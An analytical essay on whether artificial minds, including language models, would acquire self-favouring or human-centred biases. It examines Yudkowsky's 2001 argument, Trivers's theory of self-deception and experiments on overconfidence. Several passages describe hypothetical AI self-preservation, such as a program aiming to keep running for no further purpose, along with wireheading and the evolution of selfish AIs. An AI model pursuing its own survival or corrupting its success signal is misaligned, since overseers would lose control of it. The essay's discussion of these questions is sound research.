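# Whether Artificial Minds Would Develop Self-Centred or Human-Centred Biases

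## The claim that artificial minds would not centre the world on themselves

People tend to hold beliefs that favour themselves. They overrate their skill and fairness, and blame others when a plan fails. Whether an artificial mind would do the same depends largely on why people do it. If every mind that reasons about a world containing itself tends towards self-flattery, machines will too. If the tendency comes from the way humans evolved, a machine will have it only if something in how it was made produces it. A related worry is that a machine that learns from human writing will learn to treat humans as the standard for everything else, which would be a bias in favour of its makers rather than itself.

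Driving is the usual example of the human tendency. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked Swedish and American drivers to rank their skill against other people's, and in both countries more than half ranked themselves in the better half. Sound reasoning could produce some of this result. Suppose that 50 of 100 drivers are careful and never crash, while 40 of the 50 careless ones do. Sixty drivers then have a clean record, and 50 of them are careful, so each of the sixty can reasonably put their chance of being in the better half at five in six. Sixty per cent of the drivers can therefore reasonably claim to be above the median. According to *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), a replication of an older betting experiment, the economists Benoît and Dubra's criteria for such cases suggest that rational people could have given the Swedish answers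 but not the American ones.

Behaviour can mislead in the same way. In an experiment by Owens and colleagues, 64.9% of participants chose to bet on themselves, but the experimenters estimated that 57% of the excess over one half came from a liking for control and the rest from overconfidence. So a preference for relying on oneself is not necessarily a bias, and a high opinion of oneself is a bias only when it exceeds what the evidence supports. Likewise, a machine that rates its own work highly may simply do good work.

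### Four terms

An observer-biased belief is a belief about the world distorted in favour of the mind that holds it. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which also claims that artificial minds would not centre the world on themselves. According to its glossary, such beliefs are typically about how correct one's political views are, how likely one is to be at fault for a bad outcome, how trustworthy one is compared with others, and how well a project would go with oneself in charge.

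An agent has an observer-centred goal if it values its own welfare or survival as an end in itself. A traffic-control program that protects its memory because it needs the memory to predict congestion does not have such a goal. It would have one if it aimed to keep running, for no further purpose, after the city had closed its roads. Self-centred goals and self-centred beliefs can occur separately, since a selfish man may have an accurate view of his own mediocrity and a generous man may overrate his own judgement. Yudkowsky argues separately that selfish goals are also a product of evolution.

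Having a point of view is also different from being biased. Yudkowsky gives the example of a dozen people watching a sunset from a beach, each of whom sees the trail of sparkles on the water lead directly to them. Each person's view centres on that person, but none of them need be mistaken.

Human-centred (or anthropocentric) bias means treating humans as the standard or the centre when judging facts or values about other beings. An example is ranking an octopus's intelligence by how well it copes with puzzles made for human hands. A machine could have this bias without benefiting from it.

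Anthropomorphism is the error of assuming that a non-human mind works like a human one. Yudkowsky's example is the expectation that an AI will want to hit back if someone punches it in the nose. He suggests that a young AI might merely notice the punch and decide to stand somewhere else next time. He complains that people who predict self-flattering AI are anthropomorphising, and that they treat their own error as evidence that the AI would make a different one, forming observer-biased beliefs.

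### The argument of 2001

Yudkowsky published the work in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is a near-book-length plan for an AI that would stay benevolent even after improving itself far beyond human ability. In much of it, he tries to separate the traits of minds in general from those found only in humans, and in section 4.3 he does this for self-favouring belief. He remarks there that even people who work hard against the bias in themselves sometimes assume that an AI would have to fight it too.

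The argument starts from the biology of complex functional adaptations, which are traits whose several parts work together to perform a function, as the parts of an eye do. No single mutation produces such a trait. A simple version spreads first, because it helps its bearers a little. Once nearly every member of the species carries it, a further mutation that improves on it can be an advantage, and the process repeats. Each step needs a selection pressure, a reliable feature of the environment that gives carriers of the new mutation more descendants. Yudkowsky considers the human capacity for political delusion such an adaptation. He traces the pressure behind it to tribal life, in which a would-be chief who sincerely overrated himself could outdo both modest and lying rivals.

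Yudkowsky argues that the machinery behind self-centred bias would not appear in source code by itself. Without the selection history that produced it in humans, he sees no force that would make a mind's picture of the world centre on itself. An artificial mind would therefore be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of an arbitrary tadpole as in its own favour. Nobody expects a machine to overrate a tadpole, because nobody can think of a cause that would make it do so. He argues that a machine has no more cause to overrate itself, and that this seems more likely only because the minds people know are human.

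This seems right as an argument about the default, and anyone who predicts a vain machine should be able to name what would make it vain. The claim that a mind is as likely to favour tadpoles as itself is harder to defend. It requires that self-favouring beliefs can come only from complex mechanisms like those in humans, and the section does not go through the simpler causes one by one. A mind deals with itself far more than with tadpoles, so an ordinary fault in how it weighs its own record could bias its view of itself, even if it had no adaptations for politics.

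Yudkowsky sees part of this difficulty. He admits that the comparison is not strictly true of malfunctions, because a fault is more likely to affect a structure inside the mind than a tadpole outside it. His example is "wireheading", in which an AI comes to value an internal indicator of success instead of the external thing it was supposed to track. He still holds that a malfunction that makes an AI value itself should be no more likely to "carry through" than one that makes it value a quark.

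He does not explain why. He may have in mind his argument elsewhere in the work that an AI which foresaw its own wireheading would judge that future by its present goals and recognise it as a breakdown. If so, the equality holds only for a mind that can inspect its own workings and wants to fix them, which is a lot to assume. The concession is also about what an AI values, and leaves open whether errors in its beliefs would cluster around the self in the same way.

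### Evolution by test score

One objection accepts the whole argument about selection but points out that engineers might build AI by evolution, which might give it human instincts. Yudkowsky replies that he did not plan to build an AI that way. He also argues that evolution does not produce human traits in general, because particular traits come from particular pressures. An engineer who wanted an AI with human self-flattery would therefore have to duplicate the rather unusual pressure that produced it.

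In directed evolution, a designer breeds programs and keeps the best. Natural evolution makes changes without foresight and can test only whole organisms, whereas a designer can give each candidate program a cognitive test and use the score as the measure of fitness, or evolve one component at a time against a benchmark. If the score depends only on solving the problem, a flattering opinion of oneself does not raise it, so selection would not favour one.

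Yudkowsky gives an example, though it concerns goals rather than beliefs. He expects that an AI bred purely on its results at chess would develop an instinct for preserving its pawns but none for preserving its own memory system, because its pawns are constantly under threat while its code is in danger only when it loses. He thinks that even if the designer gave the first generation a desire to reproduce, blind mutation would reduce this to a simple drive to win, since winning is the only way to reproduce. More generally, selection tends to keep only the traits that the test rewards.

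That lesson can also count against Yudkowsky, because it protects against self-flattery only if the test doesn't reward it, and a badly chosen test might. He calls undirected evolution unsafe and warns that purely selfish AIs would be much easier to evolve, especially for builders who believed that all altruism is selfishness underneath. His reply covers programs that are tested separately, but not populations of programs that compete with one another for survival.

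### Three conditions

For observer-biased beliefs in particular, Yudkowsky lists what anyone would need in order to reproduce the selection pressure:

- social situations, in which competition and cooperation are possible;
- political situations, in which lying and telling the truth are both possible;
- an equivalent of facial features, meaning externally observable features that vary with how strongly the speaker believes a spoken statement and that are not easy to fake.

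The requirement about faces is the least obvious of these. If listeners could not tell whether a speaker believed what they said, liars would do as well as sincere believers, and selection would not favour sincerity.

He writes that this evolutionary context "couldn't happen by accident" and that creating it on purpose would take extreme recklessness. He adds that he wishes he could honestly say nobody would be that silly. Earlier in the work, he mentions existing proposals to develop diverse populations of AIs that would interact socially and evolve, and says this would make benevolent AI substantially harder to achieve.

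The three conditions are requirements for recreating one particular pressure towards self-favouring belief. If one is missing, that pressure will not arise, but self-favouring beliefs could still arise in some other way. Even all three together would not be enough to produce the bias, because something must also copy or strengthen the minds that benefit from their honest mistakes, and conversation between machines does not do this by itself.

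### A mind written by design

Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an artificial mind. This assumption matters most for everything after 2001, but he hardly argues for it because it was natural at the time. His AI starts from what he calls "programmer-implemented skeleton functionality" and improves its own code from there. He had a particular programming language in mind. Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, recalls a visit to his AI company in 2000 at which Yudkowsky showed him Flare, which was then under development. The glossary of the 2001 work describes Flare as a proposed successor to LISP, the traditional language of AI research, but notes that the early stages would more likely use something hacked together out of Python.

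This view assumes that such a mind contains only what someone has put into it. A later wiki summary by Alex_Altair, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, states this premise openly for retaliation, which on this view would not exist in an AI "unless explicitly programmed in". The argument about the tadpole needs the same premise.

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his AI to have read widely in Internet archives and to have met thousands, if not millions, of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote, he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the idea of punching back from its memories of human literature, but that it might just as well burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. In both cases he treated human text as something a finished mind consults, and he did not consider a mind that originates entirely from that text.

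He has since dropped the picture. The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, unlike traditional software. This description fits language models best.

A language model begins as a neural network, a large arithmetical formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it vast amounts of text, mostly written by people, and have it predict each next word or piece of a word. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's account of the central step, in which the training procedure calculates how much a tiny increase or decrease in each weight would have changed the probability of the correct output. The procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that output more probable and repeats this an enormous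 number of times, without any programmer specifying what the model should believe.

The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, say, adding more questions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

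A mind made in this way does not need to evolve the mechanisms behind human self-flattery to reproduce it, because people who had those mechanisms wrote the training text. The self and the tadpole are therefore no longer on equal terms, since human writing is full of speakers who think well of themselves and shows almost no partiality towards any particular tadpole. It does not follow that the model will favour itself, because the text flatters the people who wrote it. A model that took over this content would think too well of people, which is human-centred bias. To become biased towards itself, the model would have to learn the more general pattern that whoever says "I" deserves the benefit of the doubt, and then put itself in the speaker's place. People make that substitution without noticing. In an example from Yudkowsky's glossary, a listener who hears John Doe say that his philosophy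 is to look out for John Doe takes it as advice to look out for herself.

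## How lying and lie detection can favour sincere self-flattery

The idea that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who put it in one sentence of his foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's 1976 book on natural selection. Trivers reasoned that if deceit is basic to animal communication, selection must strongly favour animals that can spot it. This should in turn favour some self-deception, because an animal that is unaware of certain facts and motives cannot reveal them. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, quotes the sentence and suggests that it may say more for its length than anything else in the social sciences.

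The argument depends on lies producing detectable signs. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, the biggest cause of these signs is mental effort. People who lie without rehearsing have to think too hard, and in controlling themselves they blink, fidget and gesture less, pause for longer and speak at a higher pitch. Someone who believes the false statement doesn't make this effort, so they look like anyone else telling the truth.

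### Four candidates for chief

In 2001, Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to politics. He imagines four equally competent people who want to be a tribal chief twenty thousand years ago. The frank candidate admits to wanting the job for its perks. The modest candidate wants to serve the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else. The self-deceived candidate also wants to serve the tribe, and honestly but wrongly expects to do far better than the others. The liar wants the perks and says she would do better than the others, though she doesn't believe it.

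Nobody has a reason to support the frank candidate, the modest one has no campaign promise to offer, and the liar faces a tribe that has evolved to detect lies. That leaves the self-deceived candidate, who can honestly promise a great deal. Yudkowsky concludes that in a society of people with entirely unbiased beliefs, a mutation that caused this kind of honest mistake would be an advantage. He thinks the same pressure acts on beliefs about motives, so that people who seek power come to believe sincerely that they seek it for the good of others. He also sees its effects in ordinary reasoning, where people more easily accept whichever of two alternatives favours them and explain away the errors in an implausible idea that would help their side.

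The story is persuasive partly because he makes all four candidates equally competent, so the tribe loses nothing by choosing the self-deceived one. If ability varied, tribes that believed sincere boasts would often get worse chiefs, and their members would have a reason to become wary of such boasts.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) gave the fullest statement of the theory ten years later, in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that self-deception evolved because it lets people avoid the cues that might reveal a conscious intention to deceive. A self-deceiver also avoids the mental effort of lying and may suffer less retribution if the deception is discovered, presumably because people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. They add that, apart from particular deceptions, an inflated view of oneself allows a person to show more confidence than the facts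 warrant, which brings social advantages. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to divisions within the mind, such as between conscious and unconscious memories and between automatic and controlled processes.

### What the advantage depends on

A small payoff model with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a speaker who makes an inflated claim gains L if listeners believe it. Listeners catch a deliberate lie with probability d, in which case the liar gains nothing and incurs a penalty c. A speaker who sincerely believes the claim shows no signs of lying, but loses e through bad decisions based on the false belief. A speaker who tells the modest truth gains h.

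The liar gains L with probability 1 − d and loses c with probability d, for an average of L − d(L + c). The self-deceiver gets L − e. Self-deception is therefore better than lying when d(L + c) is greater than e, that is, when the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the loss from being wrong about oneself. With L = 10, c = 10, e = 3 and h = 4, this happens once d exceeds 0.15.

| Chance that listeners catch a lie | Lying | Self-deception | Modest truth |
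|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Once d passes 0.3, lying does worse than the modest truth. Lie detection alone would then keep people truthful if they couldn't deceive themselves, but the option of sincere error removes this incentive. If lying also takes mental effort, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, and this lowers its payoff by 1 unit, self-deception overtakes lying sooner, at d = 0.1.

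Removing Yudkowsky's three conditions one at a time gives mixed results. Without competition or cooperation, nobody has anything to offer the speaker, so L and h are both zero. The self-deceiver still loses 3 for being wrong, so an accurate view of oneself is best.

Without readable signs of belief, d is zero, so the liar gets 10 and the self-deceiver 7. Selection would then favour accomplished liars who know the truth about themselves. Listeners might still catch liars by waiting to see how the new chief performs, but that would expose the self-deceiver's claim too. Suppose that events expose either claim with probability q, and that the tribe punishes the liar but completely forgives the honest mistake. Lying then yields 10 − 20q and self-deception 7 − 10q. Below q = 0.3, lying yields more than self-deception, and above it, self-deception yields less than the 4 from telling the modest truth.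 Self-deception therefore never does better than both alternatives. A heavier penalty for lying would change this, but to punish only the liars, the tribe would have to know who had believed their own claims, which requires a readable sign of belief.

The possibility of lying matters less than its place in the list suggests. If nobody could say anything they did not believe, there would be no liar among the candidates, but the self-deceived candidate would still beat the modest one by 7 to 4. The pressure requires only that speakers can be mistaken and that listeners cannot easily check what they say. Lying matters mainly because it gives listeners a reason to look for signs of belief.

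So far, the listeners have taken sincere claims at face value. That is reasonable in a society of unbiased people, where Yudkowsky places his first mutant, because a sincere claim there is good evidence. Once the mutation has spread, it is no longer reasonable, and listeners would gain by discounting sincere claims. The effect depends on how they do this. If they mark down only the boasters, taking off 3 of the 10 removes the self-deceiver's advantage over the modest speaker. If they reduce everyone's credit by the same proportion, they would have to cut it by half to remove the advantage. If they subtract the same amount from everyone, the advantage does not shrink, and modest speakers lose credit because other people boast.

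Listeners need to know how earlier claims turned out to identify the boasters. Members of a small tribe who watch their chief every day know this, so the tribal setting is less favourable to sincere boasting than the story implies. A job interview is more favourable, because the interviewer is a stranger who hasn't seen how the candidate's earlier claims turned out.

Formal work on evolution supports the same conclusion as the illustration. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) cite a 2007 model by Heifetz and others as showing that there is no reason to expect evolution to produce well-calibrated agents once an agent's beliefs can influence how others perceive it.

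People can also benefit from honesty when others can read signs of what they believe. Elsewhere in the 2001 work, Yudkowsky asks why human friendship lasts through times when it brings no benefit. Part of his answer is that circumstances often reverse, so people who drop their friends too readily will lose some they later need. The other part is that people prefer loyal allies to fair-weather ones and a good observer can tell them apart, which gives true friends a mild evolutionary advantage.

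The facial signs that expose a liar therefore also expose a false friend, but they affect truthfulness differently in the two cases. A promise to stand by someone tends to come true if the speaker means it, whereas believing oneself the best hunter in the tribe does not make it true. Readable signs thus favour both real loyalty and false confidence. Yudkowsky concludes that any sufficiently intelligent mind, including an AI, would discover that alliances with approximate equals are useful, whatever its goals. Friendship that persists against one's own long-term advantage would have to come from the programmers, or from evolution among creatures that lie imperfectly.

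### Experiments on persuasion

For a long time, support for Trivers's idea was mostly indirect. Scientific American describes 2012 work by the psychologist Cameron Anderson showing that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status. Soldà and colleagues mention a study of 894 high-school boys over two school years, in which overconfidence about sport predicted growing popularity. These findings fit the theory, but popularity can also make people confident, and good looks might produce both.

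Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, ran a more direct test. In a Munich laboratory, 288 participants took a ten-minute intelligence test of 15 picture puzzles. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well. The other half were not told this. Everyone then stated privately how likely they were to be among the best two in a random group of four.

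The experimenters paid for accuracy through a standard procedure in economics. The participant states the probability that they are in the top two, and the computer draws another probability at random. If the computer's number is higher, the participant gets a lottery with that chance of winning €3. If it is lower, the participant wins the €3 only if they are in the top two. People therefore maximise their chance of the prize by stating what they actually believe.

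Participants who expected to persuade an employer put their chances of being in the top two of their group at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% in the control group. Since half of all participants are in the top two, accurate beliefs would average 50%. Comparing the average with 50% is a stricter test of overconfidence than counting how many people place themselves in the better half. The drivers in the earlier example would not count as overconfident on this test, because sixty who put their chances at five in six and forty who know they are careless, and so put theirs at zero, average 50%. The control group's average was nearly 8 points too high, and the prospect of an interview added only about 4, so most of the overconfidence was present without it. People who spend their lives impressing others may carry the habit into the laboratory, but the control group's overconfidence is equally compatible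 with explanations that don't involve an audience.

The statistical significance of the difference between the groups also depends on one member of the control group, who gave a probability of 5%. Without that person, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that the participant was being realistic, having finished outside the top two, and that their theory predicts fewer such realists among people with something to gain from persuasion. This is fair, but a second experiment with 400 participants is more reassuring, because it found a clearer difference, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (p = 0.006). Pooling the two experiments gives an effect of between 3 and 9 points.

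The payment gave participants little incentive to report their beliefs accurately. If the computer draws all probabilities equally often, the expected loss from a misstatement is the prize times half the square of the misstatement. A participant who reported 4 points more than they believed would give up about a quarter of a cent. Contestants who overstated their belief only to get into character for the interview therefore lost almost nothing. However, the instructions stressed that no other participant would see these reports. In the follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for evidence that participants wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter and found none, but they did find suggestive evidence of a motive to persuade.

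They next examined whether confidence helped contestants in their interviews. Beforehand, each contestant saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two virtual urns. The urn for contestants in the top two held 15 black balls out of 20, and the urn for the others held 5. A black ball therefore suggested, sometimes wrongly, that the contestant was in the top two, so luck made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then met four employers in turn and spoke one sentence, stating a probability of having been in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture, and could earn money by judging correctly.

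Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by 0.32 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.57. When Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the number the contestant said aloud, the figure fell only to 0.29. At face value, this means employers could detect some of a contestant's private belief beyond the stated number. If two people both said 80%, and one believed it while the other privately believed 50%, the believer would get a rating about 9 points higher. The second estimate is less secure than the first because the colour of the ball also affected what contestants chose to say, so comparing people who said the same number undoes some of the randomisation.

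If Trivers is right, sincere confidence should be worth more when listeners are better at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by giving the employers in a third of the sessions a three-minute lesson on the signs of lying, but the randomisation failed. Very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so the analysis could hardly separate confidence from real performance. Taken literally, the results would mean that the trained employers ignored confidence and recognised ability, but the experimenters consider these data too difficult to interpret. The lesson may also have been poor, since it listed fidgeting as a sign of lying, whereas Scientific American reports that liars fidget less.

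Soldà and colleagues, a team that includes von Hippel, used written essays instead of interviews. They gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test of 30 questions. Half of the participants estimated their own results, with a reward for accuracy, before learning that they had to write an essay convincing reviewers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. The group that wrote first estimated that they had outperformed 72.9% of the other participants, compared with 69.8% for the group that estimated first, although the two groups had scored almost the same. They also estimated their own scores 0.65 questions higher. But participants overall slightly underestimated their scores, so part of that second increase may have been a correction.

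Writing the essay could also have raised people's estimates without any special capacity for self-deception, as long as they failed to allow for how one-sided their search for reasons was. They had just spent several minutes collecting reasons why they did well, so those reasons were fresh in mind when they made an estimate.

Soldà and colleagues could observe part of this search because they let some participants choose ten of their answers to check. Participants preparing to write the essay chose answers that were correct 79.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those preparing an accurate estimate. This online difference came mainly from the accuracy group, who tended to check questions they had got wrong, more than from the essay group looking for good news. In a laboratory version with 100 students, the two groups were biased in opposite directions. The essay group's chosen answers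 were 11.9 points better than their overall results, and the accuracy group's were 4.5 points worse.

The other laboratory results are weaker. The essay group gave higher estimates of their scores and relative standing, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between estimated and actual score differed significantly, by 2.8 questions, but 1.1 of these reflect the essay group's lower test scores. Soldà and colleagues also predicted that letting people choose their own feedback would increase the effect on beliefs, but found no clear evidence that it did. They mention that a related finding, that people give too much weight to good news about themselves, has sometimes failed to replicate, and that some studies found the opposite.

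The simple comparisons do not settle whether the extra confidence persuaded anyone. Online reviewers guessed scores about half a question higher for the essay-first group, but their error, which takes the real scores into account, did not differ significantly between the groups. In the laboratory, neither the guesses nor the error differed significantly. Soldà and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the study as a whole that the added confidence made participants more persuasive. If so, the effect must have come through the writers' arguments or how they put them, because the reviewers had only the written words, without faces or voices.

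Together, the experiments moderately support the claim that people think somewhat better of themselves when they expect to persuade others. They give weaker support to the claim that sincere belief persuades where a lie would fail, since only the interview study compared what people said with what they privately believed. None of the experiments can show that this tendency evolved to help people persuade others.

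### Whether listeners can tell

Laboratory studies generally find that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which is a problem for the theory. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, the psychologist Aldert Vrij objects that they call people quite good lie detectors without offering evidence, that the literature contradicts them, and that their reasons for dismissing it are unconvincing. If listeners cannot recognise liars, liars run little risk of being caught, and self-deception has drawbacks without a benefit to make up for them.

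How damaging this is depends on more than average accuracy. A listener who guesses by tossing a coin will call half of all lies lies, but also half of all truths. The self-deceiver gains only from the difference between these two rates. In the illustration, let f be the chance that listeners wrongly take a sincere speaker for a liar and impose the same penalty. Self-deception then beats lying when (d − f)(L + c) is greater than e or, with the earlier numbers, when d exceeds f by more than 0.15. In a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, this corresponds to 57.5% correct judgements, so a result only slightly above 50% could easily fall short.

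However, the threshold drops as the penalty for lying rises. If the penalty is 40 instead of 10, a difference of 0.06 is enough, which corresponds to 53% correct. Modest speakers run the same risk of wrongful suspicion, so self-deception keeps its advantage over modesty unless listeners misjudge half of all sincere speakers. Weak lie detection could therefore support the pressure towards sincere self-flattery where exposure is ruinous and a flattering error does little harm, but probably not in everyday matters, where being caught lying has minor consequences.

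Another reply, from Schwardmann and van der Weele, is that laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies elsewhere. In life, people try to deceive spouses, who know them well, and professional recruiters and loan officers, who have had practice. This is plausible, but their own experiment included a lesson in lie detection to correct for the problem, and the lesson failed. Familiarity can also work against the self-deceiver, because a spouse who recognises a lie by its tone has usually heard many earlier boasts and knows how they turned out.

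Vrij also objects that people who believe their own stories are not lying. That is right about the word "lying", but the theory requires only that listeners end up with a false belief and that the speaker gains from it. The objection does, however, raise the problem that if the self-deceived candidate simply overrates himself, it is unclear in what sense he has deceived anyone, including himself.

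### Whether the mind keeps the truth

Pinker distinguishes self-deception from plain error. He would not say that an inaccurate thermostat deceives itself. For him, self-deception requires a mind to have both an accurate and a distorted representation of the same fact, and the part with the accurate one must control what information reaches the other part. He agrees with von Hippel and Trivers that the contest between liars and people trying to detect lies could explain this odd arrangement. The person presents the distorted version to others, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality.

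In the illustration, a hidden accurate belief would reduce e, because it could guide decisions that nobody else sees. If e fell from 3 to 1, self-deception would beat lying whenever listeners caught more than one lie in twenty. The experiments on persuasion do not show whether people have such hidden beliefs. A contestant who reports a 62% chance may also hold a more accurate estimate outside awareness, or 62% may be the only estimate. Pinker raises the same doubt about an earlier experiment, in which people had an inflated image of their own looks. He asks whether there is any evidence that the brain also registered a more accurate image and suppressed it.

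The pressure favours plain errors as well as elaborate self-deception, because listeners respond to the belief a speaker shows and both appear equally sincere. But the difference matters for Yudkowsky's larger claim that self-favouring belief takes complex evolved machinery. Self-deception that needs two separate representations and a barrier between them would be complex, but a plain error can be a single estimate set too high, which is simple and could result from many kinds of process.

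The usual rival explanations of self-flattery leave out the audience. They hold that a high opinion of oneself feels good or gives people the courage to attempt difficult things. Pinker argues that such benefits cannot explain why selection would favour a false belief, because a mind that needs to act differently can change its rule for acting and keep its information accurate. He gives the example of someone who keeps dressing too warmly and adjusts the thermometer to show 70 degrees Fahrenheit when the temperature is 65. The thermometer will then also show 35 when the temperature is 30, and the person will leave the potted plants outside to freeze. It would be better to keep the thermometer accurate and put on a sweater at 60 degrees instead of 65.

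He applies this to risky ventures. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds. A person who acts only when the chance seems better than 50% would have to believe it was something like 70% to go ahead. A person who acts whenever the chance is above 30% can go ahead with an accurate belief, and won't carry an inflated figure into other decisions. Scientific American similarly argues that evolution could have increased motivation without distorting anyone's view of reality.

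An audience matters because other people cannot see the rule by which someone acts, but can see some signs of what that person believes. A candidate for chief who privately rates his chances at 35% and goes ahead anyway may still look as though he doubts he will win. This is why Pinker accepts the theory for self-presentation but rejects it for optimism and self-motivation.

His argument assumes that selection could have adjusted the rule for acting as easily as the belief. He recognises that someone might deny this because the human brain is not optimally designed. He answers that without optimal design as a benchmark, one can only insist that whatever people do had to be that way. That is a good reason to distrust claims that self-flattery evolved because it motivates people, but a weaker reason to think that self-flattery always needs an audience, since a useless error can persist if nothing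 in the mind or its surroundings corrects it.

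## Self-centred beliefs that need no deception

A mind can overrate its own contribution simply because it has seen more of its own work than of anyone else's. Ross and Sicoly (2013), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, a reprint of a 1979 article, begin with two people who have finished a joint project and must decide which of them contributed more and should be first author. Often each feels that they contributed more, and both may be sincere, even with no one to impress.

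Yudkowsky traced self-favouring beliefs to a social world in which people compete, can lie and give readable signs of what they believe. If ordinary errors of memory and estimation can also produce such beliefs, a machine could have them even where no one lies or gives such signs.

### What each partner remembers

Suppose two partners each put 50 hours into a project. Each remembers all of their own hours but only 60% of the other's, which is 30. If they judge their shares by what they remember, each divides 50 by 80 and claims 62.5% of the work, so together they claim 125%. In a team of five whose members remember the same proportions, each claims 50 hours out of a remembered 170, or 29%, when the true share is 20%. The five claims add up to 147%.

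The partners' only mistake is to treat what they remember as everything that happened. A partner who knew the recall rate could divide the remembered 30 hours by 0.6, get back to 50 and claim exactly half. A rough correction also helps. Someone who believes they remember 80% of the other's hours would estimate those hours at 37.5 and claim 57%. But nobody can find the rate by searching their memory, because they can't count the hours they have forgotten. They need an outside source, such as a diary or the other partner's list.

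Unequal memory affects blame in the same way as credit. If each partner also made ten mistakes, and remembers all ten of their own but only six of the other's, each will accept 62.5% of the blame. A vain partner, by contrast, would claim more than half of the credit and less than half of the blame. Forgetting makes people's accounts of events self-centred, but this favours them only when the events are to their credit. Researchers who ask only about achievements therefore can't distinguish a poor memory for other people's work from an observer-biased belief.

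A machine could make this mistake without any evolutionary history if it had a fuller record of its own steps than of those taken by the programs it works with, and tended to treat that record as complete. For example, a program that works with four others but receives only their finished results has a fuller record of its own work than of theirs. Yudkowsky's comparison with a tadpole fails here because the program keeps no such record of a tadpole.

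The error is also easier to correct in a machine than in a person. Designers can give the machine the complete log of who did what, or remove the names from the log before it judges the shares. If it still overestimates its own share when it has the full log, unequal access to information doesn't explain the error.

Unequal access can also lead a mind to assume that others know what it knows, an error that is self-centred but not flattering. A language model that has just processed a long contract might answer a question about clause 14 as though the person asking had the contract open too.

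A fair test for this error needs two versions of a story. The first states that a drawer contains a key and that a colleague has never looked inside. The second never reveals the contents, and states only that one person has looked and the colleague has not. After each version, the tester asks the model whether the colleague knows what is in the drawer. A model that answers yes to both has trouble keeping track of who saw what. If it answers yes only to the first, it is projecting its own knowledge onto the colleague.

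### Estimates from poor evidence

People can also rank themselves too highly against others while reasoning quite well. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is believing one performed better than one did, overplacement is exaggerating how well one did compared with others, and overprecision is being too certain that one's estimates are right. People tend to overestimate themselves most on hard tasks and overplace themselves most on easy ones, although researchers had often assumed that all three errors had the same cause.

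Moore and Healy explain this by the quality of people's information. After a test, people have an imperfect idea of how they did and a worse idea of how others did. The worse their information, the closer their estimates should stay to what they expected beforehand.

Suppose everyone expects scores on a test to average 50, but the test is easy and the true average is 80. A typical test-taker leaves with the impression of having scored 80, which is 30 points better than expected. In Moore and Healy's model, this surprise has three possible explanations. The test may have been easy for everyone, the test-taker may have done better than others, or the impression may be wrong. How much of the surprise to attribute to each explanation depends on how much test difficulty, relative performance and errors in such impressions usually vary.

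As an invented example, suppose that the ease of tests and people's performance relative to others have the same variance (a measure of spread), and that errors in people's impressions have half that variance. A sound reasoner then attributes 12 of the 30 points to an easy test, 12 to their own performance and 6 to a mistaken impression. They estimate their own score at 50 + 12 + 12 = 74, but other people's scores at 50 + 12 = 62, because only the ease of the test applies to everyone. Their estimate of their own score moves 0.8 of the way from the old expectation to the new evidence, while their estimate of others' scores moves 0.4 of the way.

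Everyone therefore underestimates their own score by 6 points but still believes they beat the others by 12. If the test is hard and the true average is 20, the same weights give estimates of 26 for oneself and 38 for others. People then overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than everyone else.

Moore and Healy tested these predictions on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question quizzes (six easy, six medium and six hard) on subjects such as science, films and sport. The students earned money for ranking highly and for predicting scores accurately. Before each quiz, they expected on average that they and a randomly chosen earlier participant would each get 5.36 questions right. They estimated both scores again after the quiz, before seeing the answers.

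| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

The last column gives the lead students believed they had over the other participant, minus their actual lead. It is positive for easy quizzes and strongly negative for hard ones, as the theory predicts. These errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds, even though students learned both scores after each one. This also fits the theory, because students can't tell from earlier quizzes how hard the next one will be for other people.

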